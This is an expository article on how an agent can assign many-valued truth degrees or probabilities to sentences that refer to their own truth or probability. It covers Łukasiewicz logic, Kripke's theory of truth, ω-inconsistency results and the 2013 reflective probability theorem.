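An agent may want to record that "the soup is hot" is true to degree 0.7, although every sentence of its theory T is either true or false in a given model. Gödel codes allow two ways of doing this. T can describe a separate many-valued language, which is safe, or the many-valued language can have a truth predicate for its own sentences. The second way gives the liar sentence a consistent degree, which no classical truth predicate can do, but it causes problems once a sentence quantifies over infinitely many codes.

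### Describing a many-valued language from outside

Let M be a language with sentences such as "the soup is hot" and "the bowl is full". Each sentence of M has a code, and T has a function symbol Val that takes a code to a degree between 0 and 1. The builder supplies the degrees of the simplest sentences, and axioms for Val determine the rest. In the logic that Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s, the main axioms are

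- Val(¬x) = 1 − Val(x)
- Val(x → y) = min(1, 1 − Val(x) + Val(y))

where ¬x and x → y stand for the codes of the negation and the conditional. A conditional is wholly true if its second half is at least as true as its first, and otherwise it loses as much as the degree drops between the two. If A has degree 0.7 and B has degree 0.6, then A → B has degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9, and B → A has degree 1.

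Negation and the conditional are enough to define the other connectives. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) lists these with their degrees of truth. There are two versions each of "and" and "or".

| Connective | Degree, if A has degree a and B has degree b | a = 0.7, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B, weak "and" | min(a, b) | 0.6 |
| A ∨ B, weak "or" | max(a, b) | 0.7 |
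| A ⊗ B, strong "and" | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.3 |
| A ⊕ B, strong "or" | min(1, a + b) | 1 |
| A ↔ B | 1 minus the difference between a and b | 0.9 |

Repeating a sentence can change the degree of a formula built with the strong connectives. If A has degree a = 0.7, then A ∧ A also has degree 0.7, but A ⊗ A has degree 0.4, the strong conjunction of three copies has degree 0.1, and that of four has degree 0. The strong conjunction of n copies of A has degree max(0, 1 − n(1 − a)). The weak disjunction A ∨ ¬A has degree 0.7, so the classical law that every sentence is true or false fails. Marra notes that adding this law as an axiom turns the logic back into classical logic.

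If M has no quantifiers and its simplest sentences have fractions as degrees, T can compute every value of Val. The connectives only add, subtract and compare, so if the starting degrees are multiples of 1/10, all the others are too. If M has quantifiers, the degree of ∃x A(x) is the supremum of the degrees of its instances (the smallest number that none of them exceeds), and the degree of ∀x A(x) is the infimum (the largest number that none of them falls below). For example, if A(0), A(1), A(2), A(3), ... have degrees 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., then ∃x A(x) has degree 1 although no instance does. T can't always compute a supremum. If M contains arithmetic, T can't even define Val, because Val(x) = 1 would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The builder can still add Val as a new symbol, with the clauses as axioms.

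This method produces no paradox because M has no name for Val. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ Val(⌜G⌝) = 0. But G contains Val, so it belongs to T's language, not to M, and the clauses for Val don't apply to it. If the builder sets Val to 0 for every number that doesn't code a sentence of M, then G is true.

The method doesn't determine which degrees the builder should start from. Philosophers call this the problem of artificial precision. Marra quotes Rosanna Keefe, who asks what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. He also quotes the logician Petr Hájek's reply that fuzzy logic is about sound inference, not about ascribing degrees to particular sentences. Small differences in the starting degrees can matter a good deal in practice. The strong conjunction of twenty copies of a sentence has degree 0.6 if the sentence has degree 0.98, but only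 0.4 if it has degree 0.97. So it's worth changing each starting degree slightly to see whether the agent's decisions change.

An agent might also want to prove which formulas are valid, meaning that they have degree 1 whatever the starting degrees. A program can decide this for formulas without quantifiers. When quantifiers are allowed, the valid formulas form a complete Π⁰₂ set, according to *The complexity of fuzzy logic* (Goldstern, 1997), so no program can list them all. In classical logic, by contrast, a program can list the valid formulas by generating proofs.

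### Giving the language its own truth predicate

Now let M contain arithmetic and a predicate True that applies to codes of M's own sentences, with

Val(True(⌜φ⌝)) = Val(φ)

Both sides of True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ then have the same degree, so every instance of the truth schema has degree 1. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, showed that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic. Sentences about numbers, substitution, proof checking and the diagonal lemma therefore work as they do in classical arithmetic. Only sentences that involve True, or vague words such as "hot", can have intermediate degrees.

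The liar sentence L is equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), so its degree v must satisfy v = 1 − v, which gives v = 0.5. Classically, L → ¬L implies ¬L, which is how the liar produces a contradiction. In Łukasiewicz logic, L → ¬L has degree 1 but ¬L has degree 0.5. The classical inference uses the assumption L twice, first to get ¬L and then to contradict it. Each use of a half-true assumption can lower the degree of the conclusion.

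The Santa Claus sentence from Curry's paradox, which is equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", also gets a degree. If "Santa Claus exists" has degree 0, the sentence's degree c must satisfy c = min(1, 1 − c), so c is 0.5 and "Santa Claus exists" keeps degree 0.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, proposed the value 1/2 for the liar sentence. It is less clear what "half true" means here. *Modes of Truth* (Nicolai and Stern, 2021) describes one answer from Paul Égré, who treats "true" as a vague word that can mean "true in some respects" or "true in all respects". On this view, the liar sentence can't be true in all respects, so it is only half true.

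Three truth values aren't enough. Let S be equivalent to ¬(True(⌜S⌝) ⊕ True(⌜S⌝)). Its degree s must satisfy

s = 1 − min(1, 2s)

If the only degrees are 0, 1/2 and 1, none of them solves the equation, because the right-hand side is 1, 0 and 0 respectively. The solution is 1/3. With n copies instead of two, the solution is 1/(n + 1), and no finite set of degrees contains all of these fractions. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay that defends Łukasiewicz logic as a theory of truth, uses such strengthened liars to argue for allowing every real number from 0 to 1.

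### Why finite sets of sentences have solutions

Vezerides and Kehagias (2018), in *The Liar and Related Paradoxes*, turn any finite collection of sentences about one another's truth into a system of equations. Each sentence gets an unknown degree, and each equation sets that degree equal to the value of what the sentence is equivalent to. Suppose A₁ is equivalent to "A₂ is true" and A₂ to "A₁ is false". The equations are

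x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = 1 − x₁

and both degrees are 0.5.

Such a system always has a solution if the connectives are continuous, meaning that small changes in the degrees of the parts never make the degree of the whole jump. For a single sentence, let f(x) be the right-hand side of the equation. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal y = x at x = 0 and ends on or below it at x = 1. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where x = f(x). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of sentences. With k sentences, a choice of degrees is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the theorem guarantees that every continuous function from the cube into the cube maps at least one point to itself.

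The choice of connectives affects the solution and whether one exists. Vezerides and Kehagias list four common families, all of which use 1 − x for negation. The table shows the result each gives for a sentence S equivalent to "not (S is true or S is true)".

| Family | Degree of "x or y" | Degree of S |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | max(x, y) | 1/2 |
| Algebraic | x + y − xy | (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382 |
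| Bounded | min(1, x + y) | 1/3 |
| Drastic | if one of them is 0, the other; otherwise 1 | none |

The drastic "or" jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as both its parts exceed 0, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply.

Gödel logic, a many-valued system unrelated to Gödel codes, cannot give even the plain liar a consistent degree. In this logic, if A and B have degrees a and b, then A → B has degree 1 when a is at most b, and degree b otherwise. The negation ¬A is defined as A → ⊥, where ⊥ is a sentence of degree 0, so ¬A has degree 1 when A has degree 0, and degree 0 otherwise. The liar must have the same degree as its negation, which is impossible under this rule. A builder who wants M to have its own truth predicate should therefore check every connective for jumps like the one in negation at degree 0.

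The same problem arises if M can test for an exact degree. A sentence equivalent to "this sentence has degree exactly 0" can't have a degree if the test returns only 1 or 0. Vezerides and Kehagias avoid this by lowering the degree of "B has degree b" in proportion to the difference between b and B's actual degree. "This sentence has degree 0.5" then gets degree 0.75, because the claim is off by 0.25.

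Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution. If A₁ is equivalent to "A₂ is true" and A₂ to "A₁ is true", the two sentences can have any degree of truth, as long as it is the same for both. The builder then needs a rule for choosing between solutions.

The theorem doesn't show how to find a solution, either. An obvious method is to guess degrees, compute the right-hand sides and repeat with the results, but this can cycle forever. Starting the liar at 0.3 gives 0.7, then 0.3 again. Averaging each new value with the old one reaches 0.5 in one step, so when a program's values never settle, the cause may be a poor algorithm and not a paradox. Vezerides and Kehagias regard such algorithms as different styles of reasoning, and cite work by Patrick Grim and his collaborators in which the values for some collections of sentences oscillate or behave chaotically.

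### Kripke's gaps

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) also gives a language its own truth predicate, but it leaves some sentences without a truth value instead of assigning them intermediate degrees. Compound sentences follow the rules of Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic. A negation has no value if the negated sentence has none. A disjunction is true if either part is true, even if the other has no value, and false if both parts are false.

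The construction starts with True undefined for every sentence. 0 = 0 is true, but True(⌜0 = 0⌝) has no value. At the next stage, True applies to every sentence that was already true and is false of every sentence that was already false, so True(⌜0 = 0⌝) is now true. Later stages repeat this step, continuing beyond all the finite stages because some sentences generalize over results from every finite stage. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value, so the process must stop when no more sentences can gain one. Kripke calls this a fixed point because another step would change nothing. True then applies to exactly the true sentences of the language.

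The liar gets no value, because it could get one only if it already had one. Kripke shows that it has none in any fixed point, however the construction starts. A sentence equivalent to its own truth also has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in some larger fixed points and false in others. The many-valued approach also leaves its value open, since its equation is v = v, which every degree satisfies.

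Kripke also shows why a filter can't remove paradoxical sentences in advance. Suppose Jones says only that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Half of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are true and half are false, and he adds that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Each of these two statements is then true if and only if it is false. Both would be harmless if the facts were different, so their form alone can't show that they are paradoxical. An agent that reasons about other agents' statements could run into the same problem.

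Kripke's language can't state the truth schema. Its conditional A → B means ¬A ∨ B, so A → A has no value when A has none. Although True(⌜L⌝) and L always have the same status, True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L has no value and can't be an axiom. We can compare this conditional, which is Kleene's, with Łukasiewicz's by counting a gap as 0.5, though Kripke insists that "undefined" is not an extra truth value. When both parts have degree 0.5, Kleene's conditional has degree max(1 − a, b) = 0.5, while Łukasiewicz's has degree 1.

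The Łukasiewicz conditional doesn't work in Kripke's construction, which requires a sentence to keep its value once it becomes true or false. A conditional between two undefined sentences would be true at first, but it would become false if its antecedent later became true and its consequent false.

*Infinitesimally False* quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who called the Łukasiewicz approach "in some ways the most successful theory we've considered so far", though he was praising it only for the language without quantifiers. The approach has a reasonable conditional, and it lets φ and True(⌜φ⌝) replace each other everywhere.

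### A sentence with no degree

With a quantifier, one sentence can refer to infinitely many others. Let c(x, n) be the code of the strong conjunction of n copies of the sentence with code x. A program can compute c by starting with one copy and joining on another at each step, so T can represent it. Clemens (2008), in *Minutes*, the record of a seminar on Restall's paper, gives a function of this kind. The diagonal lemma then yields a sentence R that is equivalent to

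∃n ¬True(c(⌜R⌝, n))

where n starts from 1. In words, R is equivalent to "for some n, the strong conjunction of n copies of R is false".

If R has degree v, the conjunction of n copies of R has degree max(0, 1 − n(1 − v)), and the negation of that conjunction has degree min(1, n(1 − v)). The quantifier takes the supremum over all n, so v must equal the supremum of min(1, n(1 − v)).

- If v = 1, then n(1 − v) is 0 for every n, so the supremum is 0.
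- If v is less than 1, then n(1 − v) reaches 1 for a large enough n, so the supremum is 1. At v = 0.99, for example, this happens at n = 100.

Neither case gives v back, so R has no degree.

To see how the solution disappears, we can restrict n to the numbers from 1 to N. The equation becomes v = min(1, N(1 − v)), and its solution is N/(N + 1). For N = 1 the sentence is the liar, with degree 1/2. The degree is 2/3 for N = 2, 3/4 for N = 3 and 1000/1001 for N = 1,000, and it approaches 1 as N grows. For every N, the right-hand side is a continuous function of v. Without the restriction, it is the supremum of infinitely many such functions, which is 1 for every v below 1 but drops to 0 at v = 1, so no v satisfies the equation.

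An infinite set of sentences doesn't always cause this failure. Stephen Yablo's paradox has an endless list of sentences, each equivalent to "all the later sentences are untrue". Giving every sentence the degree 1/2 solves it, as noted in the comments on *Infinitesimally False*.

### A consistent theory without a standard model

The argument about R shows that we can't assign real-number degrees over the ordinary numbers so that every instance of the truth schema has degree 1, but it doesn't show that the theory of truth in Łukasiewicz logic is inconsistent. *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson, 2000) shows that classical Peano arithmetic can have a many-valued truth predicate that satisfies the schema for all sentences. The resulting theory is consistent, although it has no standard model.

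We can prove consistency with Brouwer's theorem. Any proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many instances of the truth schema.

1. Take the sentences in those instances and treat the degree of True on each of their codes as an unknown.
2. Give True any fixed degree on all other codes.
3. The degree of each of these sentences is now a continuous function of the unknowns. This holds even for sentences with quantifiers, because a formula has a fixed number of connectives, and so a small change in the unknowns changes all its instances by a similarly small amount.
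4. By Brouwer's theorem there is a solution, and at that solution every axiom in the proof has degree 1.

The rules of proof preserve degree 1, so the proof can't end in a contradiction. For instance, if the proof uses the truth schema only for R and for conjunctions of up to 1,000 copies of R, we can set True to 1 on the longer conjunctions, and R gets degree 1000/1001.

The full theory has models with real-number degrees, but all of them contain infinitely large numbers. In such a model, R must have degree 1, because at any lower degree the conjunction of some ordinary number of copies of R would be wholly false. Every conjunction of an ordinary number of copies then has degree 1 too. But R is equivalent to the claim that some n gives a false conjunction, so that n must be infinitely large. The truth schema doesn't apply for such an n, because c(⌜R⌝, n) isn't the code of an actual sentence.

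This is the ω-inconsistency that Restall found. A builder would notice it when the agent accepts that the conjunction of some number of copies of R is false, but finds the conjunction wholly true for every number it checks.

Classical theories of truth can fail in the same way. According to Stern (2018), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Vann McGee showed in 1985 that a theory containing Q is ω-inconsistent if it has a rule allowing the step from φ to True(⌜φ⌝) and proves three principles:

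- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
- If φ → ψ and φ are true, so is ψ.
- If every numerical instance of a generalization is true, so is the generalization.

McGee's argument uses a sentence S that is equivalent to the claim that not all of "S is true", "it is true that S is true", and so on hold. The theory proves S, and therefore each claim in the series, but it also proves that not all of them hold.

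Stern connects this result to Löb's theorem. A sentence is ω-true if it stays true however many times we put "it is true that" in front of it. If we let the theory infer a generalization from all of its infinitely many instances, ω-truth satisfies the derivability conditions D1, D2 and D3. By Löb's theorem, the theory then can't prove that ω-truth is free of contradiction unless the theory itself is inconsistent, but the first principle provides such a proof.

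### Requiring truth to commute with the connectives

A truth predicate is most useful for general claims. One natural law is that the degree to which a strong conjunction is true depends on its parts in the usual way:

∀x ∀y (True(x ⊗ y) ↔ True(x) ⊗ True(y))

Here x and y range over codes of sentences, and x ⊗ y is the code of their strong conjunction. Logicians say that truth then commutes with strong conjunction. The truth schema gives this equivalence for any two particular sentences, but the general law also covers the infinitely large codes of a nonstandard model.

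If induction applies to formulas that contain True, adding this law makes the theory inconsistent. The derivation for real-number degrees is short:

1. R has degree 1, as before.
2. By the law, joining one more copy of R to a conjunction doesn't lower its degree of truth. So True(c(⌜R⌝, n)) → True(c(⌜R⌝, n + 1)) has degree 1 for every n, including infinitely large ones.
3. True(c(⌜R⌝, 1)) has degree 1, so by induction True(c(⌜R⌝, n)) has degree 1 for every n.
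4. There is then no n, ordinary or infinite, for which the conjunction is false. R therefore has degree 0, which contradicts step 1.

The infinitely large numbers allowed the weaker theory to remain consistent, and the law together with induction takes that option away.

This is a serious loss for an agent that uses a truth predicate to trust another agent's proofs. The usual way to show that all of a system's theorems are true is to argue by induction on proof length that each step preserves truth. That argument needs both induction for True and general laws about how truth behaves under the connectives. With the truth schema alone, the agent can handle sentences one at a time but often can't prove that all the theorems are true.

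Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, says that a theorem of Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson rules out Łukasiewicz logic as a general setting for handling paradoxes, and reads Field's chapter as an attempt to salvage something. The logic does seem unsuitable for a builder who needs general laws about truth, but the quantifier-free theory is still usable.

Set theory in Łukasiewicz logic has a similar history. Every condition can define a set without contradiction, whereas in classical logic this assumption leads to Russell's paradox. But *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory* (2005) shows that assuming natural numbers with a simple induction schema makes this set theory inconsistent.

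### Attempts to repair the theory

*Infinitesimally False* responds to R by adding more degrees. R's degree would have to be less than 1, but so close to 1 that a conjunction of any ordinary number of copies of R still has a degree above 0. The essay takes its degrees from the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

Suprema and infima don't always exist among the hyperreals. For example, the set 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has no infimum, since any infinitesimal below all of its members can be doubled and still be below them. The essay therefore restricts the quantifiers to the numbers up to some infinitely large H and uses a maximum or minimum instead. R then behaves like the version with a limit N, and its degree is H/(H + 1), which is infinitesimally less than 1.

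According to the essay, the theory is no longer Peano arithmetic, because H has no successor and in Peano arithmetic every number has one. The proposal might also produce only a series of theories, each able to express truth for smaller ones but not for itself, which would bring back the hierarchy that Tarski's theorem suggests. A commenter pointed out that "this sentence has truth value 0" is still paradoxical with hyperreal degrees. The reply acknowledged that the restriction to continuous connectives is a real compromise, though a smaller one than many rival theories require. A follow-up post, *market truth*, tries to combine the proposal with a separate argument for Łukasiewicz logic, based on markets that model uncertainty about computations.

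Another approach keeps the truth schema and restricts the rules of inference. The rule of contraction allows a proof to use one assumption any number of times. The liar argument needs this rule because it uses L twice, and Łukasiewicz logic doesn't have it. Elia Zardini proposed a theory of truth without contraction in which "for some x" works like an infinitely long strong "or". This quantifier behaves as if it added the degrees of its instances, whereas the Łukasiewicz quantifier takes their supremum.

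*IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-Models* (Fjellstad and Olsen, 2020) reports two problems with the theory. First, Zardini's consistency proof contains an error. Second, the result depends on how the theory names sentences. Zardini used simple constants, and replacing them with Gödel codes and functions for computing with codes makes the theory inconsistent. The contradiction comes from an ω-inconsistency like the one above. Zardini's quantifier rule accepts infinitely many premises, so a single proof can combine the refutations of all the particular cases into an outright contradiction.

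Fjellstad and Olsen then asked whether Łukasiewicz degrees with the adding quantifier could provide a new consistency proof. These degrees can't, even when the names of sentences are simple constants. Let K be equivalent to ¬∃x True(⌜K⌝), where the quantifier is vacuous because x doesn't appear in True(⌜K⌝). If K has a degree above 0, adding that degree infinitely many times gives ∃x True(⌜K⌝) degree 1, so K has degree 0. But if K has degree 0, the sum is 0 and K has degree 1. Whether the theory's own rules also produce this contradiction depends on how they treat vacuous quantifiers.

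## Assigning probabilities to sentences that mention their own probability

An agent that uses probabilities instead of truth degrees keeps classical logic, so A ∨ ¬A always has probability 1. Sentences about the agent's own probabilities, such as one equivalent to "this sentence has a probability below 0.3", can lead to contradictions. The agent can assign probabilities to such sentences consistently, but only if it is very slightly unsure what its own probabilities are.

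### Coherence

As before, we spread a total weight of 1 over the models of T, and P(φ) is the weight of the models in which φ is true. We call such a function P coherent. Suppose T leaves A and B undecided. The models in which both are true have weight 0.4, those in which only A is true have 0.3, those in which only B is true have 0.2, and the rest have 0.1. Then P(A) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. P(A → B) is also 0.7, because A → B is false only in the models where A is true and B is false, which have weight 0.3.

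A program can't go through the models one by one. But a function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent exactly when it meets three conditions that mention only sentences:

- If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If T proves φ ↔ ψ, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ.

Every weighting of models meets these conditions. Conversely, given a P that meets them, we can find weights by building a theory at random. We start with T and go through a list of all sentences. At each one, we add either the sentence or its negation, with the probability that P gives it conditional on what we have added so far. In the example, we add A with probability 0.7 and then B with probability 0.4/0.7, so we add both with probability 0.4. We never add a sentence whose conditional probability is 0, so the theory stays consistent. The finished theory contains φ with probability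 P(φ), and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. Choosing a model in this way gives the weights.

The second condition doesn't follow from the others, but it is easy to leave out because it looks as if it does. Without it, A ∧ B and B ∧ A could have different probabilities, so swapping the parts of a conjunction is a quick test of an implementation.

### A symbol for the agent's own probabilities

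The builder now adds a symbol P to the language. The symbol applies to codes, so P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3 is a sentence that the agent can reason about and that has its own probability. P also denotes the actual probability function, which lies outside the language and applies to sentences. The outer P in P(P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3) is this function, so the expression is the actual probability of the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.3.

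If the language has no terms for real numbers, a three-place relation can replace the function symbol. It holds of a, ⌜φ⌝ and b when P(φ) lies strictly between the fractions a and b. The post *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* takes this approach.

Coherence does not make the symbol match the function. A coherent P could give φ probability 1 and the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) = 1 probability 0, so that the agent is certain of φ and also certain that it isn't. Probability reflection is the demand that the two agree. In its exact form, it requires for every φ and all fractions a and b that

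a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

No coherent function can do this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

- If P(G) is below 1, then by reflection P(P(⌜G⌝) < 1) = 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is 1, then by reflection the probability of P(⌜G⌝) < 1 is not 1. So P(G) isn't 1 either.

### Reflection with a margin

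In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that half of the exact principle is consistent. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, requires only that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

A slightly weaker converse follows. If the agent assigns positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the agent would be certain of that, so it would assign probability 0 to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b.

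According to Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four spent most of their time proving that one version after another couldn't work. They found this version the day after the workshop was due to end.

We can see how it works on a sentence W with T ⊢ W ↔ P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

1. If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1.
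2. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) > 0.3, so P(W) would be 0.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

There is no contradiction at 0.3 because the principle applies only to intervals with 0.3 strictly between their endpoints. The agent is certain that P(⌜W⌝) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.29999 and 0.30001. But it assigns probability 0.3 to P(⌜W⌝) being below 0.3, and 0.7 to it being 0.3 or more. Models in which P(⌜W⌝) is less than 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount have 30% of the weight.

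By the same argument, for any threshold p with 0 < p ≤ 1, the corresponding sentence has probability p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) reports that a logical inductor, a computable procedure for assigning probabilities, also approaches p in the limit on such sentences. When p = 1, the sentence is G, so P(G) = 1, but the agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. This belief about itself is false, though the error is smaller than any positive fraction.

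In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the paper's authors calls this limitation modest and says that a programmer never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers anyway. That seems right for decisions, because an agent that has to act differently at 0.3 and 0.2999999 has a badly designed decision rule, whatever its logic.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the workshop, announced the paper in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) and called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. One commenter objected that the proof doesn't define P by a formula of the original language. This is true, since P is a new symbol, but Tarski's argument also rules out adding a new symbol for truth. The result therefore still gives the agent something that an exact truth predicate can't.

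Reflection also has to cover sentences that contain P. The same commenter noticed that the draft stated the theorem only for sentences without P, because a prime mark was missing. That version is trivial, since a P that takes only the values 0 and 1 can satisfy it. But the proof covered the full language, where W rules out such a P.

### Why such a function exists

A reflective P has to satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, not just for W. The last section used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find truth degrees for finitely many sentences. This case involves infinitely many sentences, and the right-hand side can jump, so the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about functions whose values are sets.

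1. Let C be the set of all coherent functions for the language with P. Averaging two coherent functions gives another, because we can average the weights, so C is convex. C is also compact, which means roughly that any infinite sequence of functions in C has a subsequence that settles down to a member of C.
2. For each P in C, list all the sentences a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b that describe P correctly. Let f(P) be the set of functions in C that give every sentence on this list probability 1.
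3. f(P) is never empty. Take the standard model and let the symbol P stand for the actual function P. Giving 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to the rest produces a member of f(P).
4. f(P) is convex, because if two functions both give a sentence probability 1, so does their average.
5. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some point on. From that point, Qₙ gives probability 1 to the sentence a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, and hence so does Q.
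6. Under these conditions, Kakutani's theorem gives some P that belongs to f(P). This P gives probability 1 to every sentence that correctly places one of its own values strictly between two fractions, so it satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 5 is the one that would fail for the exact principle. If P(φ) = 0.3, the functions close to P may all give φ a probability slightly different from 0.3, so a sentence such as P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.3 could be on the list for P but not on the list for any of those functions.

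We can graph the argument for W alone. Let x be P(W), and let y be any value that a function in f(P) can give W. Then y must be 1 if x is below 0.3 and 0 if x is above 0.3. At x = 0.3, nothing on the list settles whether P(⌜W⌝) is below 0.3, so y can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph is a step with a vertical line at x = 0.3, and the diagonal y = x crosses that line at height 0.3. An ordinary function that jumped from 1 to 0 could miss the diagonal, as negation in Gödel logic does.

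Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces. C has a dimension for every sentence, so the proof needs the later infinite-dimensional version.

The 2013 draft assumes that the axioms of T don't contain the symbol P. A builder can relax this slightly by giving T induction for formulas that contain P. Step 3 still works because the ordinary natural numbers satisfy induction for any property. But axioms that restrict the values of P could leave f(P) empty.

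### What the theorem leaves open

The proof shows that a reflective function exists but gives no method for computing it, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges.

There is also more than one reflective function. Let H be a sentence with T ⊢ H ↔ P(⌜H⌝) > 0.3. If P(H) = 1, then the list for P includes 0.9 < P(⌜H⌝) < 1.1, so every function in f(P) also gives H probability 1. The proof therefore still works if we consider only coherent functions with P(H) = 1, and it yields a reflective function that gives H probability 1. The same argument works for P(H) = 0. So one reflective agent can be certain of H and another certain of ¬H, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

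The choice between solutions can affect what an agent does. A commenter on the post gives a version of the problem with five and ten dollars. Let V be equivalent to P(⌜V⌝) < 0.1, so that P(V) = 0.1. One action pays 10 unless V is true, in which case it pays nothing. The other always pays 5. The first action looks better, with an expected payoff of 9. But suppose the agent uses the symbol P to work out the probability of V given each action. According to the commenter, some reflective function has these properties:

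- The agent takes the second action with probability 1.
- In its own language, the first action has an infinitesimal probability.
- Given the first action, V has a probability above 0.5.

By this calculation the first action is worth less than 5, so the agent takes the second, as it believed it would. Reflection can't correct the mistake, because it doesn't constrain ratios of infinitesimals. A reply reports similar problems and concludes that the principle is too weak for this style of decision-making. As before, the warning sign is a strange belief about an action the agent is sure it won't take.

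### The clash with Gaifman's condition

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that ties the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of its instances:

P(∃x F(x)) = the limit of P(F(0) ∨ F(1) ∨ … ∨ F(n)) as n grows

Equivalently, the probability that all numbers have F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that every number from 0 to n has it. This is a reasonable requirement if the agent's variables range over only the ordinary numbers, but a reflective P can't satisfy it.

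For every positive integer n, the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence that P(⌜W⌝) is within 1/n of 0.3. It therefore gives probability 1 to any finite conjunction of these sentences. By Gaifman's condition, it would also give probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜W⌝) is within 1/n of 0.3 for every n. T proves that only 0.3 is within 1/n of 0.3 for every n, so the agent would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) = 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false and give W probability 0, but reflection requires 0.3.

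The failure is even worse for the sentence G. Let F(n) be the formula P(⌜G⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/(n + 1). The agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1, so it is certain that F(n) holds for some n. But P(G) = 1, so by reflection the agent is certain, for each particular n, that P(⌜G⌝) is above 1 − 1/(n + 1). The left side of Gaifman's equation is therefore 1, while every term on the right is 0. Campbell-Moore (2015) notes in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the 2013 construction fails the condition this badly. This failure is the probabilistic counterpart of the ω-inconsistency of many-valued truth, and a builder would recognize it in the same way.

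*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent, reflective P gives total weight 0 to the standard models. The agent is certain that P(⌜G⌝) is below 1 and also that it is above every fraction below 1, and no standard model can satisfy both.

That theorem depends on countable additivity, the rule that if infinitely many non-overlapping sets of models can be listed one after another, the weight of their union is the sum of their weights. The post also constructs a weighting that gives all its weight to standard models and satisfies a version of reflection, but it is only finitely additive. It works like a lottery over the natural numbers in which some ticket must win but each ticket has probability 0. Gaifman's condition still fails, because the sentences have the same probabilities as before.

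Gaifman's condition can still hold for ordinary arithmetic, however. We can take T to contain every true arithmetic sentence without P, and the existence proof still works. The agent then gives each arithmetic sentence without P probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. No program could compute this P, but it satisfies Gaifman's condition for all formulas without P, so the condition need fail only for claims about the agent's own probabilities.

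### Belief in one's own reflection

The reflection principle above is a fact about P that we state from outside. An agent that is to trust itself, or a copy of itself, should also believe it. Let C be the sentence of the agent's language that combines two claims:

- P is coherent and gives every theorem of T probability 1.
- For every φ, a and b, if a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b, then that inequality itself has probability 1.

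C is true if the symbol stands for the actual function P. Jessica Taylor proved that a coherent, reflective P nevertheless can't give C any positive probability. We can show this with G:

1. Suppose C holds and P(⌜G⌝) is below 1. By the second part of C, the sentence P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1. By the first part, so does the equivalent sentence G, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So T proves that if C holds, then P(⌜G⌝) = 1, and therefore that C → ¬G.
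3. Reflection from outside gives P(G) = 1, so P(¬G) = 0 and P(C) = 0.

So the agent is certain that a correct description of itself is wrong. Taylor and her colleagues had hoped to start with an agent that gave its own reflection principle a small positive probability, then strengthen the agent by repeatedly conditioning on that principle. The plan fails because an agent can't condition in the usual way on a sentence with probability 0.

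A coherent P can give probability 1 to its own coherence and satisfy either version of reflection alone. The version inside the language could also allow a margin of error ε. The agent is then certain of each instance. People discussing the result outlined an argument that the agent can't be certain of the general claim over all sentences when ε is small enough, but they said that someone should check the argument.

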